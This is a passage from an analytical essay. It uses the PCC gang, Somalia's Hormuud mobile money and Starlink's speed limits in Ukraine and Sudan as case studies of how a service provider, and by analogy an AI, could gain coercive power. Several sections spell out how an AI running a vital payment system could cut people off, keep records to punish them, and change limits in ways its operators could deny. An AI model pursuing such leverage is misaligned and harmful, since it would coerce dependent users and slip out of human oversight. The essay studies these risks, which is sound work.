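Their measure of violent crime included assaults as well as killings. The estimate for homicides alone also showed a decrease, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect, partly because the average favela had only about one homicide every five years. Pantaleão cites the study as evidence that the PCC reduced homicides, as do Lessing and Denyer Willis, but the study did not establish this. The hotline is also an imperfect guide. The share of favelas with a call about the PCC jumped from 46 to 74 percent in less than two months around the attacks of May 2006, when everyone in the city had just heard of the gang.

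The main rival explanation for the fall in homicides is government policy. From 1999 the state introduced computerised crime mapping, enforced gun controls more strictly and imprisoned many more people. Freire, in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil* (2018), built an artificial comparison state to estimate what would have happened without these policies. São Paulo ended up with 15 homicides per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in the artificial state, a difference of about 20,000 lives over ten years. However, the method captures the effect of everything that set São Paulo apart after 1999, including the rise of the PCC. Freire argues that the gang cannot account for much of the gap, because homicides began to fall before it expanded and also fell among women and the elderly, who are unlikely to belong to it.

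Justus, Cerqueira and Kahn (2018) found no support for the PCC explanation across the state as a whole. Pantaleão objects that they measured the gang's strength in each municipality by the number of attacks there in 2006, although the gang chose its targets for strategic reasons. According to Freire's summary, *Assessing São Paulo's Large Drop in Homicides* (de Mello and Schneider, 2010) links part of the decline to a shrinking share of young men in the population. The Igarapé Institute's *Violent crime in São Paulo has dropped dramatically. Is this why?* finds changes in policing and firearms control the most convincing explanation.

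The PCC probably reduced violence in the favelas it entered, but by much less than homicides fell across the city. Biderman and colleagues regard the gang as one mechanism among several. Even a modest effect matters here, because it means some people held back from violence on the orders of leaders who were not there to watch them. Pantaleão also finds more formal jobs, more registered firms and brighter lights at night after the PCC arrived, though he dates its arrival from the same hotline calls.

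### What an AI could use instead of prison

The PCC's leaders had authority even where they were absent because they could credibly punish people later, in prison. An AI would need people to expect that they will be at its mercy at some point. If it ran the only working payment system in a city, a trader who ignored its ruling today would still need to be paid next month, and the AI could shut the trader out. That threat would reach more people than the threat of punishment in prison, since nearly everyone needs to be paid and most people never expect to go to jail.

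An AI could easily reproduce the PCC's system of records and penalties. It could keep a complete record of every user, apply graded penalties automatically, and let lenders or employers check whether someone had defaulted. After January 2012, the PCC no longer needed to send anyone to tell a debtor he was suspended. But it still had thousands of members on the street to deliver drugs, collect money and shun people with bad records. An AI would have to find intermediaries to do such work.

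An AI would find it harder to reproduce the hold that prison gives the PCC. Inmates cannot move to a prison run by a different gang whenever they like, and police keep sending new inmates. People who use a payment system can go back to cash or switch to a competitor if there is one. The AI's hold also depends on users believing that the system will still be running when they need it. If a donor announced that it would switch off the AI in six months, a trader with some savings could ignore the AI's rulings straight away. If a government closed every other bank, it would strengthen the AI's hold over users, much as mass arrests strengthened the PCC's hold over dealers.

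Even then, an AI that had cut someone off would have little left to threaten them with. Of 63 people whom the PCC expelled with unpaid debts, 27 had left their home towns and could not be found. But they could still be arrested elsewhere in Brazil and meet the PCC again in prison. Someone who fled an AI's rulings would be out of its reach once they got to a place where people used another system.

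## Mobile money and al-Shabaab in Somalia

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and much of the country now relies on a payment service run by Hormuud Telecom, a private phone company based in the capital, Mogadishu. The service, EVC Plus, lets people keep US dollars on a mobile phone and pay each other with them. A major disruption on 2 September 2026 left users unable to complete transactions, according to Kaab TV's *EVC Plus Outage Disrupts Transactions Across Somalia* (2026).

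Hormuud supplies a vital service but has no army, and it has obeyed orders from al-Shabaab, including one to cut off its own customers' internet. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist group with links to al-Qaeda, controls large areas of the country, taxes businesses, runs courts and punishes people who refuse to pay. Hormuud's obedience suggests that supplying a vital service is not enough to give a provider authority.

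### How phones came to hold the country's money

*War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2023) traces mobile money back to the collapse of the state and its banks, when hundreds of thousands of people lost their savings. Businesspeople with ties to militias then ordered Somali shillings from printers abroad and put them into circulation. Hormuud's chairman claims that 98 percent of the currency is counterfeit, in a company statement published by Garowe Online as *Centring Somalia's mobile money ecosystem in global debates*. People who could get dollars preferred them. Relatives abroad sent money through hawalas, firms that receive money in one place and pay out cash in another through agents who often belong to the same clan.

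The largest hawala, Al Barakaat, belonged to a group that also owned Somalia's leading phone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government listed the hawala as a suspected associate of al-Qaeda and froze its assets. Thousands of customers lost access to their savings, and a joint venture based in Atlanta cut the group's international phone link. In 2002, Hormuud took over what was left, together with two sister companies: Golis, in the north-eastern region of Puntland, and Telesom, in Somaliland, which has declared independence. Al Barakaat's main owner later turned out to be Hormuud's majority shareholder. So a foreign government brought down the country's leading provider very quickly, but the provider's main owner kept enough money and connections to start again.

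Hormuud launched mobile money in 2009, following M-Pesa's example in Kenya. Telesom offers a similar service called Zaad, and Golis offers one called Sahal. The companies' agents first approached merchants and firms that paid their staff in dollars and had trouble finding enough banknotes every month. Once wages arrived on phones, workers wanted to spend them from their phones, and shops were glad to accept mobile payments because they could now charge exact fractions of a dollar. The service was free to use. The hawala Dahabshiil launched a rival, eDahab, that struggled to catch up.

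By late 2025, mobile money had reached 84 percent of adults, according to central bank figures in Dawan Africa's *Somalia's banking sector surges*. The number who use EVC Plus is less clear. Hiiraan Online's *Hormuud's EVC Plus earns GSMA re-certification* reported more than 4.5 million daily users in August 2025, but Diplomat.so's *Hormuud Telecom, Get-Phone Launch Phone Financing in Somalia* (2026) puts Hormuud's total subscribers at only 4 million.

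Estimates of how much money passes through these services differ even more. News reports still repeat a figure of 155 million transactions a month, worth $2.7 billion, which SONNA, the state news agency, attributes to a 2018 World Bank report. Connecting Africa's *Hormuud Telecom integrates mobile money service with Somali banks* gives the central bank's figure as over 650 million transactions a year, worth $8 billion, which is about a quarter of the yearly value implied by the World Bank figure. The central bank's figure averages roughly $12 per payment, which suggests that people use their phones for everyday shopping as well as for wages and rent.

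### What the company can do with a $12 payment

Suppose a teacher in Mogadishu wants to buy $12 worth of rice. If her school doesn't already pay her by phone, she registers, hands some cash to Hormuud, and gets the same amount as credit on her phone. Hormuud then holds the cash and owes her that amount.

At the shop, she enters the amount and the shopkeeper's details. For 14 years, she could have paid him without either of them revealing a name. Since January 2026, the recipient's full name has appeared before the payment goes through, according to Dawan Africa's *Somalia's mobile money giant embraces transparency with new customer feature* (2026). Hormuud then moves $12 from her balance to the shopkeeper's. He can pay his wholesaler the same way, so the cash may stay with Hormuud for a long time.

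This gives the company a large pool of other people's money. *Tax dealings* (Sahgal 2025) cites a 2017 survey in which more than 63 percent of users left most of their money in their accounts. Mobile money rules introduced in 2019 did not require operators to insure this money or to keep all of it in a form they could pay out quickly. If Hormuud failed, the teacher might lose the money in her account, as Al Barakaat's customers did.

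The operator also learns a lot about its users. Managers at Zaad can look up an account holder's identity, call history and contacts, and Iazzolino and Stremlau found that they can track down a suspected thief more efficiently than the police. In May 2026, Hormuud and a partner began offering smartphones on credit to people without bank accounts, deciding who qualifies based partly on each applicant's SIM card use. A phone company collects such information automatically, without the street reports that a PCC bookkeeper needed to judge whether a dealer was reliable.

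Zaad's managers can also freeze a customer's money, block an account, or return a payment to the sender without the recipient's consent. Nobody challenges their right to do this.

But the company uses these tools narrowly. If the teacher sends her $12 to the wrong number, it can investigate and return the money. If she and the shopkeeper disagree about whether the rice was rotten, it can collect evidence and freeze the money, but it refers cases it can't resolve to the police or clan elders. Elders argue harder for wealthy and powerful relatives than for poor ones, so the teacher may do worse with them than with a neutral judge. A company that wanted to govern could have offered to judge such cases itself, as the Taliban did with land disputes.

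### Taxes by telephone

The best account of al-Shabaab's taxes is *The AS Finance System* (2018) by the Hiraal Institute, a Mogadishu think tank that interviewed former officials of the group and businessmen who pay it. The main tax on traders is zakat, a religious levy that al-Shabaab sets at 2.5 percent of what it thinks a business is worth. Under Islamic law, traders should first deduct their debts, but al-Shabaab does not let them.

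When a trader in a government-held town sends goods through al-Shabaab's territory, its men stop the shipment and its finance department contacts him to ask what he earns in a year. If his answer is absurdly low, they impound the goods. If it is plausible, they assume that he owns up to three times that amount, so a trader who admits to earning $20,000 a year could be assessed as owning $60,000 and owe $1,500. Informants also report traders whose goods never leave government territory, and an official phones them and orders them to pay. If anyone refuses, al-Shabaab hands their file to the Amniyaat, its intelligence wing, which operates in the cities. Owners of businesses in Mogadishu's Bakara Market have to travel to al-Shabaab's territory to pay in cash.

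Al-Shabaab's collectors at roadblocks issue numbered receipts. An auditor phones them every day for the receipt numbers, and the group replaces the collectors every two months. It also hears complaints from businessmen about criminals who pose as its collectors. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, describes al-Shabaab as a parallel government that offers some protection and a fair but extremely harsh justice system. UNODC nevertheless calls the taxes "taxtortion", because al-Shabaab collects them by intimidation.

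Estimates of al-Shabaab's income vary widely. The Hiraal Institute put it at $27 million in 2018 and called its estimates conservative. The Mogadishu share, at least $3.5 million, depends on a guess that 30 percent of businesses pay. UN experts estimated that the group took in more than $150 million in 2023, according to *Repercussions for refusing to pay 'taxes' to Al-Shabaab* (2025), a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Some of the difference probably comes from what each estimate included, but the Hiraal Institute's *A Losing Game* (2020) reports that al-Shabaab had also become better at collecting taxes since the first study. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, compares an estimate of $100 million a year for al-Shabaab with about $250 million for the federal government.

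Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab revenue "improves" amid onslaught by SNA and AU forces* reports the Hiraal Institute's later finding that al-Shabaab also charges all large companies an annual zakat and a monthly fee. Iazzolino and Stremlau say phone companies clearly pay substantial sums to operate in its territory, though the details are often opaque. Without the group's support, nobody would protect their equipment there.

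### The orders of 2010 and 2014

Al-Shabaab first tried to get rid of mobile money. In October 2010, its *Statement Regarding the Closure of Mobile Money Transfer (MMT) Service in Somalia* gave Hormuud, Golis and Telesom until 31 January 2011 to stop offering it. Most of the statement is an antisemitic conspiracy theory about Western finance, but it also fairly describes dependence on the service. It warns that users would become "hostages" to the service, that the companies would decide what happened to users' money, and that foreign politicians could shut the service down as they had shut down Al Barakaat.

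Al-Shabaab probably had other motives for the ban. Iazzolino and Stremlau think the militants had trouble monitoring the payments. The Somali government said in *Somali Government condemns ban of mobile money transfer services* (2010) that the companies had refused to let al-Shabaab raise funds through the service. A BBC report on MyJoyOnline mentions that the group could tax hawalas more easily than mobile money.

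When al-Shabaab banned mobile money, an official at one company told the BBC that it "had no option but to obey", according to Finextra's *Somali Islamists ban mobile money*. But the ban was so unpopular that al-Shabaab soon relaxed it and allowed the service to continue with a limit of $200 per payment instead of $2,000. Al-Shabaab taxed people and needed their cooperation, so it had a reason not to take away something they used every day. This gave the companies some protection without their having to threaten anyone.

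Al-Shabaab tried something narrower in January 2014, when it gave phone companies 15 days to shut down mobile internet. It said the service corrupted morals and let its enemies follow its fighters' movements. *Spy fears* (Guled, 2014) reported that the second complaint apparently referred to drone strikes. The government urged the companies to ignore the order, according to *Internet usage thrives in Somalia* (Hiiraan Online, 2014). But they began to comply on 21 January.

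Hormuud's shutdown reached Mogadishu as well. The owner of an electronics shop there told IPS (2014), a news agency, that his sales had dropped dramatically and that he couldn't understand why the government had done nothing. TMCnet's *Al-Shabaab Internet Blackout Disrupts Lives, Provokes Outrage in Southern Somalia* (2014) reports that on 1 February, after Hormuud had refused to pay $50,000, militants stormed its main building in the southern town of Jilib and ordered the staff to shut down the phone system. 4G coverage now reaches more than 70 percent of the population, so the internet ban did not last everywhere.

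This is an example of capture, in which an outside party, usually an armed one, takes over a provider's revenue, rules or choice of users. Al-Shabaab took part of Hormuud's revenue and, for a while, decided what the company could sell, without having to run a phone network. The capture was partial because Hormuud could still refuse a payment, and it may have refused others. Devex's *Some aid groups affected by mobile Internet shutdown in Somalia* cites a single source who said the company had stopped paying protection money before the shutdown. If that is true, al-Shabaab may have ordered the shutdown partly to collect a debt.

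Much weaker groups could do something similar. In April 2011, Ahlu Sunna Waljama'a, a Sufi militia that fought al-Shabaab, banned Hormuud from its part of central Somalia because the company had not paid $2,000 a month. Hormuud returned after a few weeks.

In principle, Hormuud could have threatened al-Shabaab in return. Every side in the war needs mobile phones, and Iazzolino and Stremlau credit this with helping the companies keep operating. The Hiraal Institute found that al-Shabaab moves its money through transfer agencies and banks, with accounts in its officials' names. But cutting off a district's phones would hurt customers at least as much as fighters, and al-Shabaab can collect cash and attack phone masts. According to Garowe Online's *How to disrupt Al-Shabaab revenue streams in Somalia*, many money transfer firms are afraid to make legally required reports on people who move more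 than $10,000, in case al-Shabaab retaliates. Armed groups could threaten an AI's intermediaries in the same way.

### Why Hormuud did not become the governor

Many armed groups in collapsed states don't govern either, so the obvious explanation, lack of force, may be incomplete. In *Fictional States & Atomized Public Spheres*, Reno (2017) argues that armed groups in such places fight over social and commercial networks more than over territory. He blames the way rulers governed before the collapse. After surviving a coup attempt in 1978, Somalia's president gave up building institutions and set patronage networks against each other to stop anyone from organising against him. When his government fell, people with good business connections used them to recruit and arm followers, and fought for control of the networks.

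Reno adds that families in these wars protect themselves by keeping links to every group that might matter, and that militias switch sides whenever one militia seems about to dominate. This frustrates anyone trying to build a government. Al-Qaeda's organisers complained that their Somali recruits cared more about their clans than about the cause.

Al-Shabaab fits only part of Reno's argument. It makes money from trade in cities it does not hold, as he would expect. But it also collects a uniform livestock tax across southern and central Somalia, audits its officials and runs courts, so it looks more like the older kind of rebel government that he thinks has become very hard to organise.

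Hormuud behaves more like Reno's families. It deals with al-Shabaab in the countryside and with the government in Mogadishu. A payment network is worth more when it crosses front lines, because a herder in one zone can sell to a trader in another. If Hormuud had claimed to rule any of these places, it would have become a rival to whoever held them and would probably have lost access. The same would apply to an AI that served several armed groups' territories.

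Clans help explain both how Hormuud survives and why it doesn't rule. Founders of Somali phone companies usually sell the first shares to members of their own clan and to local and religious authorities, and they hire staff from whichever clan dominates an area. If someone damages a mast, the employees' relatives have a duty to seek a settlement. Foreign phone companies don't operate in Somalia, partly because they lack such ties. An AI would also begin without them, so nobody would be obliged to defend it. Clan ties would also make it hard for Hormuud to win identity legitimacy from other clans, because Somalis associate each company with the clan of its main shareholders and identify Hormuud with the Hawiye.

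Hormuud also had little to gain from governing. It already builds some roads, pays zakat to charity and provides security for its own equipment. Judging land disputes would cost money and make enemies. Sahgal cites the political scientist Ken Menkhaus's view that powerful Somali businesses wanted predictable security, but not a state strong enough to regulate and tax them. A misaligned AI might seek control for some other purpose, in which case low taxes and a large market share would give it no reason to stop.

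### Power over the government

Some of Hormuud's power may be hidden. Sahgal interviewed 110 officials, businesspeople and experts between 2020 and 2022, and found that phone companies had considerable influence over the federal government. One expert told her that the companies financed political campaigns, gave officials senior positions and bought MPs' votes. Hormuud's main shareholders came largely from President Hassan Sheikh's clan, and the company held majority stakes in a bank, an electricity company and a construction firm.

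Phone companies resisted a communications law for 12 years. When parliament passed it in 2017, it no longer included an article requiring them to pay corporate income tax, and industry representatives got three of the nine seats on the regulator's board. Tax officials could not tell what the companies earned, so the finance ministry would ask Hormuud for a monthly sum and the two would negotiate, a sign that the government had little authority over the company.

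Sahgal illustrates the companies' economic power by comparing the $1.2 billion that circulated in mobile money every month with a federal budget of $268.5 million for all of 2017. This exaggerates the gap, because the money belonged to customers and the same dollar may be counted each time it changes hands. Measured by revenue, the companies together still took in more than the state raised domestically. A 2016 estimate put the whole sector's yearly revenue at $160 to 220 million, while the government raised about $113 million domestically that year.

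Since then the government has gained some power over the phone companies. Their tax payments rose from $3.9 million in 2014 to $42.8 million in 2021. Sahgal attributes this partly to debt relief, which required Somalia to raise more revenue and promised new foreign money that politicians and businesses both hoped to share. In February 2021, the central bank gave Hormuud the country's first mobile money licence, more than a decade after the service began. Dawan Africa treats the display of recipients' names as a sign that the government finally has leverage over the company, and reports that everyone must link their SIM cards to a national identity number during 2026. A tax law passed in 2025 sets an 18 percent rate for large businesses, though as of October 2025 the regional governments were still working out the rules.

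Hormuud is also expanding its plans into work that banks and government agencies usually do, according to ITWeb Africa's *Hormuud anchors Somalia's digital economy*. When the company signed an agreement with Germany's development agency in 2026, a Somali minister thanked it on the government's behalf for representing the country's private sector abroad, as allAfrica's *Somalia's Hormuud Telecom Signs Digital Economy MOU With Germany's GIZ* reports.

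The central bank can presumably withdraw the licence it granted Hormuud, but wages and shop payments would stop, and more than 145 aid organisations that distribute cash through EVC Plus would need another way to reach people. Rivals could take over some customers, though perhaps not quickly enough. Hormuud might therefore be very hard to remove, even though few Somalis treat it as having authority over anything beyond their accounts.

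## Starlink in Ukraine and Sudan

Starlink is a satellite internet service that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, launched in 2019. Ukraine's army uses it to steer many of its drones, and in western Sudan it is often the only way to phone a relative or receive money. Al-Shabaab could give Hormuud orders because its fighters could reach the company's masts and staff. No militia can reach a satellite, so SpaceX resembles an AI in a distant data centre more closely than Hormuud does.

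Ukraine has a working government, so events there mainly show what power a provider can have over a state. Sudan is closer to the city in the first section. Its army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023, and banks and phone networks have stopped working in much of the country.

### Limits by place, terminal and speed

A Starlink customer needs a terminal, which is a small dish and a Wi-Fi router. The dish exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit, which pass the traffic to ground stations connected to the rest of the internet. The stations that serve Sudan are all in other countries, as a network engineer in Darfur explained in Sudan Tribune's *Starlink offers fragile digital lifeline for Darfur's displaced* (2026). Starlink therefore keeps working when a government cuts its own cables and switches off its phone towers.

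SpaceX can refuse to connect any Starlink terminal inside a chosen area. For instance, Starlink does not work over Russia, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. SpaceX can also restrict service to terminals on an approved list, or disconnect any terminal that travels too fast.

Suppose a clinic, a supply truck and a drone flying at 300 km/h each have a Starlink terminal in the same district of Ukraine. A ban on the district would disconnect all three. A whitelist would disconnect any terminal not on the list. A speed limit of 160 km/h would disconnect only the drone, and the clinic's staff might never hear of it. A speed limit therefore lets the operator remove one military capability while leaving nearly everyone else's service unchanged.

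SpaceX also sells a military-grade version called Starshield, whose biggest customer is the Pentagon. Some of the equipment it supplies to US forces is separate from Starlink. But Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reports that the Starshield terminals in Ukraine use the same satellites and receivers as household Starlink, and it calls the distinction there largely a matter of branding. The Ukrainian Starshield terminals differ mostly in their contract and the limits that SpaceX applies to them.

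### Ukraine before the speed limit

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk to extend Starlink's coverage to Ukraine. Musk agreed, and by May the army's communications depended on the service.

Musk grew less enthusiastic as Ukraine began to win battles. Hindustan Times reports that SpaceX introduced geographical limits around Crimea in the autumn of 2022, and that Ukrainian naval drones lost connection at about the time Ukraine was trying to attack Russian bases there. But Musk has said that the service was never on near Crimea and that he refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Reuters reported in 2025 that he also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Kherson province in September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were retaking territory, and that at least a hundred terminals lost connection. SpaceX called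 the report inaccurate.

People who followed these decisions disagree about Musk's motives. Some suspect that Vladimir Putin had phoned him, which Musk denies, and others say he feared a nuclear war. A senior American official at the time thought Musk had convinced himself that preventing a third world war was his job. Whatever the reason, if the reports are right, a private citizen decided where a foreign army could use its main communications system.

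Musk had threatened to turn Starlink off altogether. In 2024, Joe Biden's administration negotiated a deal with him that lifted the limits on the service over the occupied regions of Ukraine, and the first Starshield terminals arrived.

By early 2026, Russian forces were also using Starlink, including on attack drones. In January, SpaceX agreed to a Ukrainian request for a whitelist, and by February only approved terminals worked in Ukraine. SpaceX also limited how fast terminals could travel, though accounts differ. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), terminals rebooted after two minutes above 90 km/h. Hindustan Times gives the limit as 72 km/h and adds that SpaceX first applied it to Starshield too, then lifted it for Ukraine's Starshield terminals. Ukrainian drone units had to move to the more expensive Starshield contracts.

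Russia lost its access to Starlink and had no good replacement, because its own satellite network, Rassvet, was losing satellites faster than Russia could build them. The whitelist was a success for Ukraine, but it also left Ukraine's fast drones dependent on one type of contract with a company that had just shown it could impose an effective speed limit.

### The limit of 160 km/h

On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones stopped working. Many drones drifted until they crashed. Nobody had warned the army, which found out during operations, according to LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026). By 15 October, terminals worked in motion again, but only up to about 160 km/h (100 mph), down from 400 km/h according to LB.ua.

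Full speed returned on 24 October. In the second week of November, Ukrainian drone units reported that the limit was back. An official quoted in Minval Politika's *СМИ* said the limit disrupted 10 percent of missions on the first day, 50 percent on the second and all on the third. By late November, Ukrainian officials said normal service had resumed over government-held territory and the limit applied only over land Russia occupied. Mint and Hindustan Times describe the November limit as covering occupied areas from the start, so it may have seemed to narrow partly because officials better understood where it applied.

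The speed limit mainly affected strike drones that fly 50 to 200 km to hit Russian supply lines, and interceptor drones that chase Russian attack drones. The strike drones normally fly at about twice the limit. One of Russia's jet-powered attack drones, the Geran-5, can reach 600 km/h, according to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026). At that speed it covers 10 km in a minute, while an interceptor held to 160 km/h covers less than 3 km. Soldiers with terminals on the ground barely noticed the limit, and neither did the pilots of short-range drones, which mostly use radio or fibre-optic cable.

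How much damage the limit did is unclear. The campaign against supply lines had been very effective over the summer, when Ukrainian sources said it had cut Russian fuel deliveries by road by 60 percent. That figure gives an idea of what the limit put at risk, but doesn't measure the limit's effect. Ukraine's air force reported intercepting about 80 percent of attacking drones in early October, but without a comparable figure from later in the autumn, we can't tell whether the limit changed that rate. The claim that every mission failed came from an unnamed official who wanted the limit lifted, and it can't have covered slow drones, because those kept flying. Hindustan Times thinks Ukraine may have exaggerated the danger to its cities for political effect, though it regards the danger as real.

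Pilots told Mint that the speed limit could seem random. Sometimes their drones reached 200 km/h over occupied land, and sometimes the connection failed at low speeds. Slower drones were easier to shoot down, so a unit might need more of them to hit the same target. One pilot called this "a gradual loss of efficiency". UNIAN's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield призводить до значних втрат дронів* cites two military sources who said that some missions lost very large numbers of drones and that commanders cancelled others.

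### Who ordered it

Nobody has admitted ordering the limit. Musk wrote on X in mid-October that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* reports that President Donald Trump told reporters it wasn't him and he didn't think it was Musk. SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers that the cause was a technical error, then said in November that nothing had changed. The White House also called the October disruption a technical malfunction, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

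A malfunction is very unlikely to have caused the limit. It was close to a round number, 100 miles per hour. It went away and came back, and by late November the area it covered matched the territory Russia held. Ukraine also tested its terminals in EU countries, where they worked normally. Somebody almost certainly chose these settings, and SpaceX, which operates the network, was in the best position to apply them.

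The two main news investigations disagree about who gave the order. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story, cites two US officials and a Western official who said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Starshield needed to be slowed for Ukraine's military. The officials did not say who in the White House had made the decision. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, but the White House would not say whether anyone else there had. A senior Ukrainian official also said Kyiv had been told that the White House made the decision, according to UNN's *The order to restrict Starlink for Ukraine* (2026).

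Four days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself. The Journal's sources disagreed about whether Trump knew beforehand, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026). One said Musk had contacted several senior officials, including the president, before the restrictions began, while some US officials insisted he had acted alone. Once the news was out, SpaceX and the White House tried to agree on a statement that they had coordinated their actions.

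An American government source gave Hindustan Times a third version, in which the October decision bypassed the Pentagon and followed neither normal procedure nor a presidential order. Insiders doubted that political officials had thought of a speed limit, because their later statements showed confusion about the technology. A former American official suggested that Musk began the limit with the "implicit or explicit" understanding of the president and his negotiators.

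That last suggestion would reconcile much of the reporting. If Musk proposed a limit to people in the White House and took their reaction as approval, some officials could honestly say that the order came from the White House and others that it came from Musk. But this is a guess, and most of the sources are anonymous officials with an interest in blaming someone else.

The confusion continued into December. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, and that NATO could not tell who was responsible for the Starshield limit. On 2 December, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in Brussels that restrictions remained and that he hoped they would be corrected. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he had checked the night before and Starlink was working as intended. He described Starshield as a separate defence contract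 that was not yet final.

The limit was harder to resist because Kyiv did not know who was responsible for it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said in October that Kyiv could "only guess" who influenced the decision. An AI provider could make this problem worse, because if it changed a limit on its own, its operator and the operator's government might both truthfully deny ordering the change.

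### Pressure without a stated demand

Many Ukrainians thought the limit was meant to pressure them. Trump had been telling Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that they saw the limit as pressure during peace talks. "They are trying to train us," a drone commander said. Ukraine does not use Starlink for its long-range attacks on refineries, so the limit did not hinder them, but it could still work as a punishment for them or a warning of something worse.

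Leverage usually works through a demand, as when al-Shabaab told Hormuud to pay or have its office closed. Here nobody took responsibility, so nobody could publicly state what Ukraine had to do to get its drones' service restored. Musk came closest when he accused Ukraine in October of using the civilian service for lethal attacks, in breach of Starlink's terms. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also pointed to the terms of service, according to The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military*. But Ukraine's drones were using Starshield, and SpaceX had known for months how Ukraine used it. According to Hindustan Times, the drone unit told SpaceX each time a strike destroyed a terminal, and SpaceX supplied a replacement under a renewed contract.

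Even with no demand attached, the limit also affected events by making some operations impossible. Zelensky objected that applying it to occupied territory meant partly accepting that the territory was not Ukraine's. Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. Whoever drew the new limit's boundary had to decide which parts of Ukraine to treat more like Russia, a decision governments would normally make.

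### What the provider's home government can do

SpaceX is an American company that sells Starshield under US government contracts, so Washington has more influence over it than Kyiv does. Washington used that influence in Ukraine's favour in 2024, when it negotiated the deal on occupied regions, and probably again in October 2026. Mint reports that Trump asked Musk to restore the service after a backlash, including from US lawmakers. The American source in Hindustan Times credits the partial restoration to the Pentagon, which sent SpaceX a notice that it was not meeting its obligations.

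American officials have nevertheless said they have no such influence. Rubio said that although the Pentagon sells and operates Starshield, "We cannot direct a private company." According to Zelensky, Rubio also told him that the US government controlled Starshield more than SpaceX did. So Ukraine had to lobby both the US government and SpaceX, and each could refer it to the other.

Political pressure, the political scientist's usual remedy, had mixed results. Alpert (2026) argues in *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* that countries used to buy weapons and use them as they liked, but now subscribe to systems that someone else maintains. Alpert says the relationships Zelensky spent years building in Washington are of little use when a private company sets the terms. The October restoration counts against this, because pressure from lawmakers seems to have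 helped. In November, the same kind of pressure failed. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, had announced an investigation of the Pentagon's role, a bipartisan group in Congress had demanded a full account, and Democratic senators had told Musk to preserve his records, but the limit was still in place in early December.

An AI provider in a foreign data centre would probably be in much the same position as Starlink. Its home government could protect users from the provider, or use the provider against them and deny doing so. People in a failed state would have even less chance than Ukraine did of influencing the provider or its home government, since they would have no president to appeal to Washington for them.

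### Blackouts and phone money in Sudan

Sudan's internet began to fail within hours of the first fighting in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. The phone company MTN blocked its internet service on instructions from the telecoms regulator. New Lines Magazine's *Sudanese People Don't Have the Luxury of Hating Elon Musk* suggests that these instructions really came from the army. Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) reports that the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordered the networks shut down. Since July 2023, Darfur, Kordofan and parts of Khartoum and central Sudan, all then under RSF control, have had little or no coverage.

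In February 2024 the RSF took over internet providers in Khartoum, and a nationwide blackout cut off 30 million people for almost a month. RSF supporters said the RSF was trying to get service restored in Darfur. Civil society groups agreed that the army had ordered the Darfur blackout, according to Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan*. Two of the three main providers resumed service within three weeks by building new data centres in army-held Port Sudan, but the RSF would not let them restore it in Khartoum and al-Gezira states.

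Both sides had a financial reason to cut off telecoms in their own territory as well as their enemy's. Ammar Qasim Hamouda, a telecoms expert, told Madibu in an interview for *Three years of blackouts in western Sudan* that taxes make up about 40 percent of telecoms revenue and go to the army-aligned government's finance ministry. The RSF could therefore deprive the army of tax by shutting down a network. Looters also damaged networks by stealing cables, generators and solar panels.

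Many Sudanese lost access to their money when they lost the internet. The RSF had looted banks in several cities, transfers between banks had broken down, and cash was scarce. Millions came to rely on Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's phone app. TRT World's *Smuggled Starlink dishes bring internet lifeline in war-torn Sudan* describes how Issam Ahmed used a Starlink dish in the town of Tamboul to receive money through the app from his son in Saudi Arabia. He immediately transferred it to a currency dealer in exchange for cash.

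Ahmed depended on two companies, because he needed Starlink to open Bankak and would have had little use for an hour of internet without the app. The bank's app can also fail, and intermittent outages in September 2026 disrupted payments and markets (Amgad, 2026, *Bankak outages disrupt Sudan's digital payments and markets*).

### Smuggled dishes and RSF fees

SpaceX does not officially offer Starlink in Sudan. Smugglers bring in dishes through Libya, Chad, South Sudan and Eritrea, and relatives abroad or local entrepreneurs pay the subscriptions. Starlink lets customers on its more expensive plans take a dish across borders, but in early 2024 none of its advertised plans allowed people to use it as they were doing in Sudan.

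Most people buy an hour at a time from whoever owns a dish. In the early days in Ed Daein, a town in East Darfur, an hour cost 3,000 Sudanese pounds. In 2026, Saleh Yaqoub was charging 1,000 pounds in Tawila, a Darfur town full of people who had fled the RSF's capture of El Fasher, though he accepted 500 from people in desperate need. His subscription cost $120 a month. At about 3,000 pounds to the dollar, the rate Madibu uses, he had to sell 360 hours a month at full price to cover it, or 12 a day. Dozens of people were waiting in his shelter, so selling that many was not difficult.

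Sudan's army-aligned government banned Starlink devices in December 2023, and the regulator blocked imports, but the ban had little effect on smugglers. The government partly backed down within three months, when the army announced that it would donate dishes to residents of Omdurman, part of greater Khartoum, where it was having trouble restoring the ordinary network.

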